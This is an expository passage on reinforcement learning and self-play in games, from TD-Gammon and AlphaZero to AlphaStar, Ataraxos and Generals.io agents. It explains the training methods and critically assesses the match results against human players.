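Here $w$ stands for the network's weights, $Y_t$ for its estimate at step $t$, and $\alpha$ for a small learning rate. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position $k$. Suppose White's estimated chance of winning goes from 0.50 to 0.60 in one move. The first estimate was probably too low, so the rule raises it. It also raises the estimates for earlier positions, by amounts that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ per step. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the position one step earlier gets 0.7 of the correction and the one before that gets 0.49. At the end of the game,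 the actual result replaces the next estimate, the only point where real outcomes enter the calculation.

The method did not look promising at first because games with random weights on both sides often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games, however, the network had learned to hit lone checkers, avoid leaving its own exposed, and occupy new points.

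Tesauro trained his previous program, Neurogammon, on recorded expert games and gave it hand-made features. It won the backgammon title at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. A self-play network that received only the raw board position reached about the same level after 200,000 games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to the input, the self-play network became much stronger than Neurogammon and every other program. Because both programs used the same features, most of the difference came from how they learned, although self-play also supplied far more games than any collection of expert play could. The network with the added features became TD-Gammon 1.0, so the program that played the masters relied on human-designed features.

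| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

TD-Gammon lost all three series, and in 1998 it also lost a 100-game series to the world champion by 8 points. The margins are too small to rank the players, since a single gammon at doubled stakes is worth four points, more than the whole margin in the 40-game session. The later versions also looked two moves ahead and used a formula from the 1970s to handle the doubling cube, neither of which came from self-play.

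The evidence that TD-Gammon surpassed human strategy comes from analysis of its individual decisions. Analysts test a backgammon move with a *rollout*, in which a computer plays the position to the end several thousand times with different dice rolls and averages the results. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-ranked players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games, using rollouts for the difficult decisions. He concluded that it evaluated positions far better than he did, though people still did better in some technical endings where calculation helps.

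The clearest case is an opening move in backgammon. For 30 years, experts who rolled 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, risking a hit for a strong position if the opponent missed. In TD-Gammon's rollouts, splitting the two rearmost checkers did better. Robertie published the analysis in 1992, a few leading players did well with the new move in tournaments, and by 1995 the old one had almost disappeared. The rollouts alone would be weak evidence, since they used TD-Gammon to test its own choice of move, but the tournament results came from games between people.

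### The game or the learning?

Earlier self-play programs had tended to stall, and Tesauro attributed TD-Gammon's continued improvement partly to the dice. They push the players into a wide range of positions, whereas a program playing itself at a game without chance may explore only a narrow set of lines and develop a strategy that fails against other play. The dice, combined with the rule that checkers move only forwards unless hit, also ensure that even random play eventually produces a winner.

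In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) trained a backgammon network without a learning rule, starting with all 3,980 weights set to zero. In each generation, they added random noise to the current champion's weights and played the altered network against the champion in paired games, with the same dice rolls for both sides. If the challenger won, which at first meant taking three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 generations, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best networks won about 45%.

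They attributed this success to the nature of backgammon and to the changing opponent. They took positions from their network's games against itself and played each one out with 200 different sequences of dice. While the two sides' checkers could still hit each other, each side's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. Moves therefore nearly always mattered, and a player could still learn from the game after an early blunder. Backgammon also has no draws, which in other games allow two copies of a program to settle into a safe routine and stop improving.

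To test how the choice of opponent affects learning, they trained networks against fixed champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Learning against the weakest champion was quick at first and then slowed, while learning against the strongest began slowly because the network almost never won. A network that played its own current champion did better than all three because its chance of winning stayed near one half. In the Pong experiment by Tampuu and colleagues, training against a learning opponent also produced a stronger player than training against a fixed program.

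Pollack and Blair claimed to have reached roughly the level of Tesauro's original 1992 networks, and concluded that his learning method was not essential. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied by testing those 1992 networks against Pubeval. The one with as many hidden units as Pollack and Blair's network won 55.7% of 10,000 games. He estimated that it was 400 to 550 rating points stronger than theirs, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his network won at most 41% of its games. Its weights were still very small when it stopped improving, which suggested that it had learned only a simple weighted sum of the pieces on the board.

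That reply refutes the claim that the two methods were equal, but the argument about backgammon itself still holds, because random changes, each tested over a few games, would hardly produce a competent player in a less forgiving game.

### AlphaZero's search-and-learn loop

Chess programs have long combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores each position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue used it to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Experts had refined the evaluation functions of the strongest programs by hand over decades.

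This approach did not succeed at Go until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo made a type of move on the fifth line from the edge that teachers recommend only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that players thought the operator had made a mistake, but now regard the move as reasonable. AlphaGo had begun by imitating expert games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without them. In December 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

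AlphaZero's network takes a position $s$ and produces two outputs. One is a list $p$ of probabilities for the legal moves. The other is a value $v$ between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs several hundred simulations from the current position. Each one follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
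2. The network evaluates that new position, and the program adds the result to the average value of every move on the path.
3. The program counts how often the simulations tried each move from the current position. The shares of these visits form a second list of probabilities, $\pi$, and the program draws its move from them.
4. When the game ends, the program labels each position with the result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the player who was to move.
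5. Training adjusts the network so that $p$ comes closer to $\pi$ and $v$ comes closer to $z$, and new games begin with the improved network on both sides.

In step 1, Silver and colleagues (2018), in *Science*, describe a search that favours moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the network, and a high average value. As a formula, the simulation chooses the move $a$ with the largest

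$$Q(s,a) + C\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the move, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, and $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term shrinks each time the search tries a move. A move that the network underrated will therefore still get some attention, and will get more if the results are good. This method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, leaves most moves almost unexamined, while the traditional chess search must consider every move that could change its conclusion.

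The quantity that training reduces in step 5 is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. To illustrate the other two, suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and gives the position a value of 0.2. The search tries the moves 200, 560 and 40 times in 800 simulations, so $\pi$ is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. If the player goes on to win, the first term is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The second is about 1.09, and would be 0.75 if $p$ matched $\pi$ exactly. Training raises the second move's probability and the position's value. The next search from a similar position then starts with a higher probability on the better move and can use its simulations to look further along that line.

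So the network learns from the search and in turn improves it. In 1995, Tesauro expected that self-play in games without chance would need an outside source of variety. AlphaZero introduced variety by adding random noise to the network's move probabilities and by drawing moves from $\pi$ during training instead of always playing the best one.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero's main opponent in chess was Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2016. Google DeepMind (2018) says that AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish after four hours of training. According to the news site chess24, that was 300,000 steps into a nine-hour run of 700,000 steps. Each step used 4,096 positions. Training was this fast because DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

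*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that AlphaZero, which started from random play and was given no knowledge beyond the rules, had defeated Stockfish. In 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Each side had one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put much work into how the program divides its time between moves. DeepMind used a version that was a year old and gave it a memory table that was small for the number of processor threads. Stockfish also played without an opening book, a stored list of good first moves. Tord Romstad, one of its original authors, said that these choices made the result hard to interpret. The objections left the size of AlphaZero's advantage in doubt, though none of them implied that it was weak.

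DeepMind answered with a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish in early 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with a much larger memory table. Scientific American reported that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* notes that the book let Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White, though not enough to win the match.

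AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, but the match was closer than this sounds because most games were draws. Counting each draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 57.5%. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to convert scores into ratings, this is a lead of about 50 points, half the lead implied by the first match. Luck is still not a plausible explanation for so many more wins than losses.

Some doubt remained about whether the matches were fair, because AlphaZero ran on specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors, and the two kinds of hardware cannot be matched exactly. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. DeepMind also ran the matches itself and never released the program. Volunteers provided an independent check by rebuilding the method from its published description as an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero. Leela beat Stockfish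 in the TCEC finals of 2019 and early 2020, which were played on the tournament organiser's machines.

### Stockfish after AlphaZero

In September 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to its evaluation. The design came from computer shogi, where Yu Nasu had devised a network small enough to run quickly on ordinary processors. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can reuse most of the network's first-layer calculations from the previous position. Stockfish kept its traditional search, which still examined tens of millions of positions a second. The developers first trained the network on positions that Stockfish itself had scored. They later added data from self-play games by Leela, a rival program, so Stockfish learned partly from Leela. In February 2024 they removed the last of the hand-written evaluation.

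Stockfish then won every TCEC final from the summer of 2020 to the end of 2024, usually against Leela. The organisers choose the opening positions in these finals, and each program plays both sides of every opening, which removes most of the old dispute about opening books.

These later results change how AlphaZero's victory should be interpreted. Learned evaluation of positions outperformed hand-written rules so thoroughly that the developers deleted the rules they had written. But the human-designed search method, combined with a learned evaluation, beat a system that followed AlphaZero's design throughout. A match between whole programs could not separate the effects of evaluation and search, which became clear only through the developers' later changes.

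### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a computer game that differs greatly from board games. Two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one character, or hero. In a typical game of about 45 minutes, each of OpenAI's agents took about 20,000 actions while seeing only part of the map.

OpenAI Five trained for ten months with the policy-gradient method PPO. It played about 80% of its games against its current policy and 20% against past versions, which reduces the risk that it forgets how to beat old strategies. The designers added shaped rewards for events such as killing an enemy hero, collecting gold and destroying buildings. They subtracted the opposing team's average reward to keep the game zero-sum. They gradually shifted each agent's reward from its own achievements to the whole team's, so that the agents first learned individual skills and then cooperation.

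In August 2018, an early version of OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams. On 13 April 2019, the final version beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for several days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. The two results support each other, since the match against OG tested the system against the best available opponents but lasted only two games. Many of the public teams were weaker, but thousands of people had a chance to look for weaknesses, and a few teams won.

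Dharna and colleagues list OpenAI Five among agents with superhuman performance, as measured against top professionals. This is true only of a restricted version of Dota 2, in which players could choose from 17 heroes out of more than 100 and OpenAI had removed some items and abilities. Hand-written scripts also bought OpenAI Five's equipment and chose the order in which its heroes gained their abilities. Its win over the professional team OG is strong evidence that learned play surpassed skilled human play in the restricted game.

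### Ataraxos

Stratego is a war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, then moves them one at a time to find and capture the opponent's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece, when both are revealed and at least one leaves the board. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on an online platform in 2022, but this result did not establish that it could beat the best players. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* that the paper on DeepNash's successor, Ataraxos, appeared in *Nature* on 1 October 2026.

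Ataraxos comes from university researchers, not from a company. Sokota and colleagues trained three networks for it:

- A *setup network* arranges the pieces. It places them one square at a time and learns from the results of the games that follow.
- A *move network* is the policy–value network. It gives a probability for each legal move and predicts whether the game will end in a win, a loss or a draw.
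- A *belief network* estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. It trains on finished self-play games, in which the program can look up the true answer.

The setup and move networks trained together, with the first supplying starting positions and the second choosing the moves that followed. When an ablation replaced the learned setups with random ones, progress levelled off, partly because the move network adapted to opponents who arrange their pieces at random. The team began training with large updates and strong regularisation, which keeps play varied, and reduced both over time. Sokota and colleagues compare this variety to a reserve of energy. When they reduced the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost the capacity to learn and often became easy to exploit.

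During a match, Ataraxos searches before each move. The belief network produces many complete guesses at the hidden pieces, with likelier arrangements appearing more often. For every candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these guesses, using the move network for both sides, and averages the predicted results. It then updates its move probabilities with one step of magnetic mirror descent and draws its move from them. In the match it ran 1,000 such continuations, each 40 moves deep counting both sides, and took about 1.26 seconds per move.

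The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, so it doesn't adjust to a particular person. People arrange and move their pieces differently, so the team made the belief network more reliable against them by randomly switching off parts of it during training. This is a standard way to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, a four-time world champion who had spent over 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% with draws counted as half a win. Even the best Stratego players have to take risks and play unpredictably, so they lose to strong opponents more often than chess champions do. No human player has won by such a margin at this level.

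The conditions were more favourable to Niemeijer than in most matches of this kind. The games took place over three weeks, so he could rest and prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 per win and $50 per draw. He also knew that the program would not adapt to him, so if he had found a reliable weakness, he could have used it repeatedly. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of all 20 games, cites another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, who considered this a large handicap for the program.

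Sokota and colleagues calculate that if the players had been equal and the games independent, a result this good would have had a probability of less than 0.00026. This is the chance of a fair coin landing heads at least 15 times in 16 tosses (17 in 65,536), and it leaves out the draws. The researchers point out that the games were not really independent, because Niemeijer was learning from one to the next. The following month, visitors to the 2025 world championship played 40 games against Ataraxos and won 2. These visitors chose to take part, and many were presumably weaker than Niemeijer, but they played in a wider variety of styles than one opponent could.

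The team also built a version for Barrage Stratego, in which each side has only eight pieces. It won four series of 50 games against three of the four highest-ranked players, including two series against the top-ranked player.

Ataraxos's main training run used 16 graphics processors for a week, and its belief network used 4 for four days. Clubic puts the cost at under $8,000 at 2025 rental prices, compared with several million dollars to reproduce DeepNash. The $8,000 figure is believable, since it works out to roughly $2.60 an hour for about 3,100 processor-hours. The Czech site Root.cz, in *AI poráží nejlepšího hráče hry stratego*, reports that DeepNash trained for three months on 1,024 Google chips. Ataraxos needed about one thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, so cheaper hardware explains only part of the saving.

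### What these games have in common

Ataraxos was cheap to train because its simulator was fast. The team wrote the simulator for graphics processors and designed it to process roughly 10 million board positions a second. Training used 208 billion steps. Such a simulator is possible only when the rules are fixed and known exactly, so Sokota and colleagues limit their claim about practical uses to problems for which people can build fast and accurate simulators. Tesauro saw the same limit in 1995 when he considered applying his method to financial trading, where a program might have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from.

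The rules of every game in this section also define a winner. Results are less clear where success depends on language or on understandings between partners. According to Clubic, a bridge program beat world champions in 2022, but only in a version without bidding, the phase in which partners tell each other about their cards. Meta's Cicero, which negotiates with people in the game Diplomacy, reached the top 10% of players in an online league, and its creator described it as human-level.

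The number of human opponents was small as well. TD-Gammon 1.0 faced three masters, OpenAI Five beat one champion team, and the evidence for Ataraxos in full-size Stratego comes mainly from games against one man. Even a champion has little time in twenty games to find a flaw in a policy that has played 163 million. Go programs stronger than any human have lost to opponents trained specifically to attack them, even though human amateurs could beat some of those opponents.

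## Experiments that remove human input from training

AlphaGo learned from human games before it beat Lee Sedol. Those games may have taught it strategies it would never have found by itself, or they may have kept it from finding better ones. To find out, DeepMind trained agents without human games in Go and in StarCraft II, and got opposite results. Later work on the online strategy game Generals.io helps explain the difference.

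### Go with and without expert games

AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. DeepMind first trained the move network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by self-play. The second network learned to predict the winner of games that the move network played against itself. People also designed some of the features used to describe each position.

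*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero. Its single network started from random weights and received only the stones on the board and the recent moves as input. It learned through the same loop of search and self-play that AlphaZero later applied to chess. The first run took about three days and produced 4.9 million games.

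As a control, the team trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the move correctly in 60.4% of the test positions, better than any earlier program. The self-play network was worse at predicting both human moves and the winners of professional games, but within 24 hours of training it was beating the human-trained network, and it ended up much stronger.

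Predicting a person's move is a different skill from finding a good one, since a perfect imitator would copy the person's mistakes too. The self-play network and the human-trained network had the same design, so design can't explain the gap in their playing strength. But the human-trained network only imitated people and never practised against itself, so the experiment compares self-play with imitation. It doesn't show whether studying human games first would limit a program that then trained through self-play.

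After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, although it ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips and its opponent on 48. But removing the human games was only one of the changes. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new network designs on the same set of self-play games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining AlphaGo's two separate networks into one added about 600 more. Much of the 100–0 score therefore probably came from better network design.

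A closer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind first trained it on human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts of earlier versions. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it 89–11. Training on human games clearly didn't stop Master from surpassing people. It may have made Master weaker, but we can't tell from this match because the features and rollouts could also have affected the result.

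Without seeing a human game, AlphaGo Zero found five common *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that Go players memorise. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was weak. After 47 hours, it most often played a corner invasion that professionals also use, which it later replaced with a new variation. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that the variants it came to play most often were previously unknown.

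Beginners at Go learn early to see where a *ladder* will end, when one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* attributes the delay to the program learning by semi-random experiment, without being able to extrapolate a pattern.

### AlphaStar and its league

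In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races with different units, and they see enemy units only when their own are close enough. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of decisions, each with roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent that relied on human games throughout training. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the network trained by imitation. In some games, it also received extra rewards for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed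 the first 20 units and buildings.

The opponents came from a *league*, a population with three kinds of agent:

- *Main agents*, one for each race, are the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They play about a third of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against saved copies of agents from the whole league.
- *Main exploiters* play only against the main agents and look for weaknesses in them. Once an exploiter beats all three in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the system saves a copy and resets the exploiter to the imitating network.
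- *League exploiters* play against all the saved copies, looking for strategies that nobody in the league can handle. The system sometimes resets these too.

The league is a relative of the PSRO method, which also trains new policies against a growing collection. A plain average over past players would waste many games on opponents that the agent already beats. AlphaStar's main agents therefore choose a saved opponent $B$ with probability

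$$P(B) = \frac{(1-x_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-x_C)^p}$$

where $x_B$ is the agent's current chance of beating $B$, the sum covers all candidate opponents, and $p$ sets how strongly to favour hard ones. Suppose an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With $p = 2$, it meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. A rare strategy that defeats the agent then gets plenty of attention, whereas in a plain average it would hardly count.

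The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days each and produced almost 900 saved players. DeepMind tested the three main agents under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. They reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. They won 61 of the 90 games in the final test. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls this the first time that an AI reached the top league of a widely popular esport without any restrictions on the game. OpenAI Five had played Dota 2 with only a small subset of its heroes.

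To make the contest fairer, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and gave it a camera view like a human player's. The server had about 90,000 ranked players, so well over a hundred people probably rated higher. Vinyals and colleagues note that anonymous games don't measure how well the agent would perform against someone who played it repeatedly. The result is good evidence that AlphaStar played at an expert level, but it doesn't show that the agent surpassed the best human strategies.

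### AlphaStar without human games

The team ran the ablations in a smaller setup with one map, one race, and main agents only. A program that never acts scores zero on the Elo scale used in these tests.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
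| The same, with strategies from human games to follow | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data had a rating of 149, lower than the 418 of the easiest opponent built into the game. A rating of 149 corresponds to an expected score of only about 70% against a program that does nothing.

More surprisingly, reinforcement learning added just 84 points to the imitating agent when nothing kept it near human play. The penalty for departing from human play added another 380. Human games were apparently more useful as a continuing influence than as a starting point, because they kept the agent trying a range of sensible strategies when its own learning might have narrowed them to a few.

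The choice of opponents mattered less than the human data, which all the agents in this comparison used. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the league raised the main agent from 1,540 to 1,824. Plain self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as the mixture of self-play and games against past players, but it led to more forgetting. Its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

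Each run in the ablation lasted $10^{10}$ steps, which would take an agent a little over two of the main run's 44 days at the speed Vinyals and colleagues report. Human data made an enormous difference within that budget, but the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could learn StarCraft II without it in a much longer run. It also doesn't show whether the penalty for departing from human play kept AlphaStar from finding better strategies.

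### Generals.io from rules to self-play

Generals.io is simpler than StarCraft II but poses some of the same problems. Two players each start with a base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. A player wins by capturing the other's general. Armies grow on the land a player owns. Capturing a neutral castle takes 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces new units. Players see only their own cells and adjacent cells, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. Each player can make one move every half second.

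For years, the strongest program was Human.exe, by a hobbyist called EklipZ. It contains no machine learning. Each turn it goes through about thirty plans in a fixed order of priority and plays the first one that applies. Straka and colleagues describe the standard algorithms behind these plans:

- To gather an army, it looks for a branching path that collects the most units for the fewest moves (a prize-collecting Steiner tree).
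- To expand, it treats units as a flow through regions of the map and finds the cheapest way to route them.
- When several paths look useful, it selects the most valuable combination that fits into the turns available, as in the problem of packing a knapsack.
- For defence, it works out where it can intercept an approaching army at a narrow point.

Human.exe also tracks armies that have disappeared from view by following them along several possible routes, and it uses changes in the scoreboard to estimate where the enemy general is. Its strategy is entirely human-designed, and it regularly ranked among the top players.

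A learning agent called zero v3 narrowly overtook it in 2025. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained this agent with three kinds of help. It first imitated 16,320 games involving highly rated players, which they had selected from 347,000. It then played against its three most recent predecessors. Finally, it received shaped rewards:

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = r + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

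Here $r$ is the ordinary reward for winning or losing, and $\phi$ measures the agent's lead in land, army and castles. The agent gains reward when its lead grows and loses reward when it shrinks. This form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because, with no discounting, the extra rewards over a whole game add up to the final value of $\phi$ minus its starting value. It can still change which policy the agent finds in a limited time.

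Without shaping, the agent soon learned to gather its army and attack, but experienced players could fend this off. The shaped agent beat the unshaped one in 71.9% of 2,000 games. Adding the pool of predecessors produced an agent that won 70.2% of its games against the shaped one. After 36 hours of training on one graphics processor, zero v3 won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe and reached the top 25 on the public ranking. It won only about a tenth of its games against the top five players.

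### An agent without demonstrations or shaping

The 2026 agent by Straka and colleagues used none of the three kinds of help. It started from random weights, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and trained only against its current self. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The team then entered the agent on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026, where it came first in all ten weekly standings.

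| Opponents | Won | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rated games | 946 | 201 | 82.5% |
| People rated 100 or above | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |
| Human.exe | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| zero v3, in unrated games | 22 | 1 | 95.7% |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu were the two highest-rated human players, and the community considers Mithraaaa the best of all time. Their rows include a few games played after the two-month period. A connection failure caused the loss to zero v3.

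This is stronger evidence than most matches against champions, because Mithraaaa played 256 games against the same unchanging agent and had ample opportunity to find a weakness. The result against shimatetsu is less certain, since an equally skilled player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. The agent and its opponents were all limited to one move per half second, so the agent could not win by issuing more commands.

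The size of its lead on the ladder is less certain. The ten weekly standings share players and games, so they aren't ten independent tests. When the team recalculated Elo ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in the period, the agent came first in every version, leading by 137 to 156 points depending on how heavily the formula weighted recent games. The estimated chance that another player was at least as strong was 0.3% when the ratings reflected a long run of games, and 25% when they reflected only about the last ten.

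Two additions helped the agent learn without human examples or a pool of opponents. The first was to deploy a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. After the early rounds, this average beat the latest network by an average of 65 Elo. The team suspects that it preserves responses to older strategies that the latest network no longer faces, which is part of what a pool of past opponents does. The second was to train only on the quarter of moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions. Many moves come from games that one side has already effectively won, and skipping them halved the time per round.

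### What the reward ablation found

zero v3's developers had found shaping necessary for robust play, so Straka and colleagues tested it again. They trained eight smaller agents on smaller maps, four with shaped rewards and four with only the final result. All were otherwise identical. In the shaped version, an agent that went from level land to a lead of 55 cells to 50 earned about 0.11 at once, compared with 1 for winning the game.

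The team paired each shaped agent with an unshaped one from the same random start. After 24 hours of training, the shaped agents led by about 150 Elo on average. After 48 hours, the average lead had fallen to about 90, with two of the four pairs level and the shaped agents ahead by 152 and 219 points in the other two.

The early result agrees with the 2025 experiment. A win rate of 71.9% is equivalent to about 160 Elo, so both studies found a similar advantage for shaping after a short run. The newer study also followed the agents for longer, and some of the advantage disappeared. The final agent trained on about ten times as many frames as those in the ablation, and the team expects the gap to shrink further at that scale. The team did not train a shaped agent for that long, so shaping might have made the final agent even stronger, although the ladder record shows that the agent could beat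 the best human players without shaping.

### Why the results differ

Human input mattered most where an untrained agent was least likely to discover anything useful by chance. In Go, even random players eventually fill the board and one of them wins, so every game provides some information. AlphaGo Zero could also use the exact rules to search ahead and find better moves than its network produced on its own.

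Useful discoveries are much rarer in StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To benefit from aircraft, it has to construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and control them well, over thousands of steps. Until it can do all of this, trying to use aircraft makes it lose more often, so reinforcement learning discourages the attempt. The agent can see complete strategies of this kind in human games.

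OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a similarly complex game, without demonstrations, but its designers supplied shaped rewards for intermediate successes and scripted some decisions. This suggests that demonstrations are only one way to get an agent past the early stages of training, although the two projects differ too much for a direct comparison.

More training can also make up for less human guidance if the simulator is fast enough. The zero v3 simulator processed about 3,500 frames a second on an ordinary 12-core processor. Its replacement reached 42.8 million frames a second on one graphics processor when the players moved at random. The 2026 agent trained on roughly 40 billion frames, judging by the number and size of its training rounds. At its reported speed, the older simulator would have needed more than four months to produce them. During training, the new simulator ran at a small fraction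 of its maximum speed because the network also had to choose moves and learn from them, but simulation was no longer the main delay.

AlphaStar learned from the full commercial game and had no comparable shortcut. Training each of its 12 agents required running 16,000 matches at once, and the league used about 400,000 chip-hours, compared with 672 for the Generals.io agent. The chips are different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it shows why a long StarCraft II run without human data would have taken a great deal of computing.

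### Human choices that remain

In all three games, people still supplied the rules, decided what the agents could observe, and designed their networks.

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaStar | Generals.io agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | None | 971,000 | None |
| Extra rewards | None | For following human strategies | None |
| Training opponent | Best version so far | League | Current version |
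| Observations | Board and recent moves | Lists of units, an overview map and a camera view | 38 map layers and two histories of the opponent's totals |
| Network | Design from image recognition | Several parts, chosen for how well they imitated people | Transformer that reads the map in 3-by-3 blocks |

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that they kept in AlphaGo Zero. They gave the program the exact rules, including how to score a finished game, and used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the value of a Go position. They also tuned the program's search settings with a network from a preliminary run.

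The Generals.io agent's observations reflect more human judgement. Some map layers record where it last saw enemy units and how long ago, so the network doesn't have to learn to remember this. Another layer shows how far the game is into the 50-turn cycle that ends with all of a player's land producing new units. These layers reflect a person's understanding of what matters in the game, though they don't indicate which move to make.

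Straka and colleagues also gave their agent a curriculum. In a full-size game, the generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent rarely reaches the enemy general by chance. The team found that training at the full distance from the start was not effective, so training began with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart. Once the agent won at least 60% of its test games against an opponent that moved at random, the distance increased, and after five stages it matched the full game. The final reward included no guidance about land or armies, but the curriculum addressed the shortage of early successes, as shaped rewards and human games do in other systems.

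## How strategies change from round to round

The Generals.io team started the two generals close together and moved them apart as its agent improved. Researchers call a planned sequence of tasks like this a curriculum. Agents that learn from one another can create a similar sequence without anyone planning it. Several research teams have recorded their agents' behavior throughout training, making it possible to trace a strategy from its first appearance to the counter-strategy that defeated it.

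### The automatic curriculum

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call this self-made sequence an *autocurriculum*, or automatic curriculum. They introduce the idea with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to fill the edge, which takes 72 stones and encloses the other 289 points. A player who finds it has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way and the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

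Leibo and colleagues conclude that an agent's environment limits how clever the agent can become. If an agent learns alone, people can raise that limit only by building more and harder environments, which is as laborious as designing video games. When several agents learn together, each one is part of the others' environment, so the environment can become harder as they improve.

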